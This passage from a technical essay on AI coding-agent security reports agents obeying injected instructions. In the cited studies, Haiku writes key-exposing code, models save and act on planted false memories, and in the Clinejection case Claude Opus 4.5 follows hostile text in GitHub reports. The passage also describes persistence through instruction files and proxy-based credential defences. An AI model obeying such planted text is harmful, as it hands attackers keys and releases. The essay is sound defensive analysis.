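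Haiku's own earlier code also made the attack more likely to succeed in later sessions. In the three-session tests, Haiku wrote the key-exposing code in 60% of first sessions and 100% of last ones. Gadgil and colleagues attribute the rise to Haiku finding the same code in a file it had written earlier, which made it less likely to treat the code as suspicious.

Destroying the sandbox would have stopped these attacks only if the hostile text was stored nowhere else. But developers often keep CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md in the project's repository, and every new sandbox then downloads them with the code. Haiku's file would also have come back if somebody had merged it.

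Removing the source of the text may not help either. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) analyses skills, add-ons that give an agent new instructions or tools. A malicious skill can write to instruction files, and its changes usually remain after the user removes the skill. The paper also cites a flaw in Claude Code, found by Check Point Research, that let a malicious repository run commands before the user had agreed to trust it. A fresh sandbox that downloaded the same repository would have been exposed again.

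The two experiments' results seem to conflict on how easily outside text gets into an agent's saved files. Gadgil and colleagues found this difficult in early tests, while Huang's group succeeded in most trials. The choice of models may explain part of the difference, since Huang's group ran Claude Code with DeepSeek and Qwen models instead of Anthropic's own. Agents may also be more cautious about writing to instruction files than to a memory they expect to update.

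In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied AI assistants whose memory is separate from any sandbox. They tested six models using 700 combinations of a document and a false memory about the user. When the models managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the false memories about the user's preferences or how the model should behave, and 91.5% of those meant to change its later actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2% and 6.5%, respectively.

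They then mixed false memories with ordinary ones and started new sessions. If an agent's task was related to the false memory, the system retrieved it in 94% to 98% of tests, depending on the model. Once the memory was in the agent's context, the agent acted on it in 60% to 89% of tests. The attack succeeded at every stage in 3% to 66% of related tasks and in at most 5% of unrelated ones.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some of their successful attacks by hand on public websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 tests, and Kimi did so in 22. These results show that the problem exists in real products, but they don't estimate how often a typical attack would work, because the researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded.

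Destroying a sandbox would not have stopped this attack, because the assistant's provider stores the memory outside it. Better instructions to the model helped, but not reliably. One set reduced the share of false preference memories saved by Kimi-K2.6 to 6.2%, but the share rose to 64.6% when the researchers adapted their attack.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) inserted hostile text into one tool result and followed it through 155 series of sessions, using five memory systems. Each session started with a fresh conversation and whatever the memory system retrieved. This is close to giving an agent a fresh sandbox but the same memory, and the attack still worked.

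When a series of tasks stayed within one kind of work, an agent running GPT-5.6-Luna did what the attacker wanted in 8% to 21% of later tasks, depending on the memory system. After an automated search for more effective attack wording, the range was 9% to 46%. At those rates, a team running 40 such tasks a day with one shared memory would have roughly 3 to 18 affected tasks daily.

The hostile text also spread, because when an agent obeyed it, the memory system could record the result as a new entry containing the same instruction. Deleting only the original entry may therefore leave copies behind.

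The attack was weaker when the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations. The agent then did what the attacker wanted in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and with one memory system it never did. But with Memora, another system, at least one later task went wrong in 45% of series. Yang and colleagues also found that Graphiti stored the hostile text in almost every series but retrieved it in only about a third of later tasks in the single-area tests. Changing how an agent selects memories may therefore reduce the risk, even if the agent still stores hostile text.

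### Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

An owner can also keep credentials out of the sandbox. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes one way to do this. A program in the sandbox sends a request without a key. Outside the sandbox, a proxy, a program that handles network traffic for another, intercepts the request. It checks which sandbox sent the request and where it is going, adds the right key and passes it on. The sandbox receives only the reply.

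The proxy can also enforce rules that the outside service doesn't offer. It might allow only requests that read data, or let an agent download packages and then cut off its network access. The owner can change the rules during a task, and Cloudflare suggests that an agent could ask its user for permission when it needs more access.

Having a proxy add keys to the agent's requests is more flexible than giving the agent temporary credentials, which many services don't support. But the proxy has to decrypt encrypted requests to add the keys, so Cloudflare makes each sandbox trust a certificate that allows this. An intruder who controlled the proxy could read the traffic and use the keys, so the proxy needs the same protection as the program that manages single-use runners.

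Anthropic also moved credentials out of the sandbox. Originally, code that Claude wrote ran in the same container as the tokens, so an attacker only had to write text that persuaded Claude to read them. The company now keeps the tokens for customers' own tools in a secure store, and a proxy fetches them when Claude uses a tool. Anthropic considered giving the agent narrower tokens instead, but thought this relied too much on assumptions about what Claude couldn't do with a limited token.

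An intruder may still be able to use a key without seeing it. DataRobot, which sells AI software, acknowledges in *Credentials should never reach the model* that hostile text can still make an agent attempt a call it shouldn't. A process left in the sandbox could make such calls too, because the proxy may be unable to tell its requests from the agent's.

Keeping the key outside the sandbox still limits the damage. The intruder can use the key only through the proxy, under its rules, and loses access when the owner destroys the sandbox. Gheist's operators could use their stolen GitHub tokens from any computer until somebody revoked them.

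### Three tasks for one agent

Suppose an agent maintains a small open-source library. On Monday it answers a stranger's bug report, for which it needs only to read the code and post a reply. On Tuesday it updates a dependency, which requires a write token, and on Wednesday it publishes a release, which requires the publishing key. The bug report contains hostile instructions, and the agent follows them.

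The table compares four ways to set up the agent. In the two with a persistent sandbox, the hostile text leads the agent to start a program that keeps running.

| Arrangement | Tuesday's update | Wednesday's release | What the owner must do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept sandbox | Leftover program takes the write token | Leftover program takes the publishing key or alters the release | Destroy the sandbox, replace both credentials, check the repository and release |
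| Fresh sandbox, shared memory | No leftover program, but a hostile note may make the agent choose a bad version | Agent may publish the bad version or obey another note | Clean the memory, check the repository and release |
| Fresh sandbox, fresh memory | Nothing carries over in the sandbox or memory | Nothing carries over, unless it reached the repository or a cache | Check anything Monday's task wrote elsewhere |
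| Kept sandbox, credentials outside it | Leftover program can't copy the write token but may be able to use it | Leftover program can't copy the publishing key but may use it or alter the release | Destroy the sandbox, check the proxy's records, repository and release |

The kept sandbox repeats the PyTorch problem. A fresh sandbox with shared memory removes the program but not the note. If the agent obeyed the note 21% of the time, the highest rate in Yang's single-area tests before the search for better wording, the chance that at least one of the two later tasks went wrong would be about 38%, assuming the tasks are independent. A person who reviewed the update might still catch a bad version. The owner could reduce the risk by making the agent's memory read-only while it answers strangers. GitHub applied much the same rule to caches after the TanStack attack.

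An agent that starts each task with no memory of earlier ones has to learn about the project again every time. The owner can put the most useful information in an instruction file and have a person review every change to it. That takes some work, but a short file is much easier to check than hundreds of notes that an agent wrote for itself. A malicious new dependency could still steal the current write token, as it could in any CI job.

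Keeping the sandbox and moving the credentials outside it is convenient, and Cloudflare sells sandboxes that work this way. A developer requests a sandbox by name and gets the same one each time, while the proxy adds the keys. This may be a reasonable compromise for the first two tasks. It is a poor way to build a release, because an intruder can alter the program being published without stealing the key, as happened at SolarWinds.

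A similar problem affected Cline, an open-source AI coding tool. In December 2025, its maintainers added an agent that read and answered new reports on GitHub. *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), a post on Khan's blog, explains that anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by opening a report, and that the agent could run commands. Khan tested hostile instructions on a copy of the repository, and Claude Opus 4.5 followed them every time.

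The agent's job didn't have Cline's publishing tokens, which limited the immediate damage, as Willison (2026) noted. But the job could write to a cache that the nightly release job also used, so an attacker could reach the tokens much as at TanStack. Running both jobs on fresh machines would not have prevented the theft, because they would still have shared the cache. The tokens for nightly releases could also publish ordinary ones.

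Khan reported the weakness on 1 January 2026 and published it on 9 February, after trying several times to reach Cline. The company removed the agent's workflow that day and stopped using caches in the release jobs that handle publishing credentials. It also tried to revoke its publishing tokens but deleted the wrong npm token.

On 17 February, somebody used the still-active token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. According to *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), an entry in OSV's database of software vulnerabilities, the only change was that it also installed OpenClaw, which is not malicious. Cline released a corrected version about eight hours later and changed how it publishes to npm, so that the release job gets temporary credentials. On his blog, adnanthekhan, Khan presumes the person exploited the weakness he had reported, but he could not confirm it.

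If the npm token had been stored only in a proxy, an attacker could not have copied it from the release job and used it eight days after Cline thought it had revoked the token. But an attacker who controlled the release job might still have published a malicious version through the proxy while the job ran.
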